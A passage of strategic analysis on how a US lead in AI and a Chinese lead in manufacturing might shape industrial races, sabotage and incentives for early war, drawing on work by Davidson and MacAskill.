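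Very short doubling times would reverse this conclusion. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case that economies could double every week in *When will AI transform the physical world*. At that speed, the leader could close even a 230-fold gap in about eight weeks, so a four-month lead would be enormous. But such speeds probably require technology far beyond today's robots, and the leader would have to develop it before its rival caught up in AI.

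Davidson and MacAskill also consider whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race that follows. Such a state could clear land, ignore local objections and direct materials to the factories it wanted. China would only need AI good enough to run its factories, which it could get a few months after the leader through theft, imitation or its own research.

The leader might use its better AI to sabotage the follower's factories, or refuse to sell the follower chips. The follower might bomb the leader's new robot factories, which would be large, fixed and hard to hide. O'Brien's account of German industry suggests that these factories would need air defences, and those would need interceptors too.

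If the United States stays a few months ahead in AI and China keeps its lead in manufacturing, the United States would gain most from a short war fought with software and weapons it already has, while China would gain from a war long enough for its factories to affect the outcome. Each side would therefore have a reason to plan for a different kind of war, and the United States would be under more pressure to strike early.
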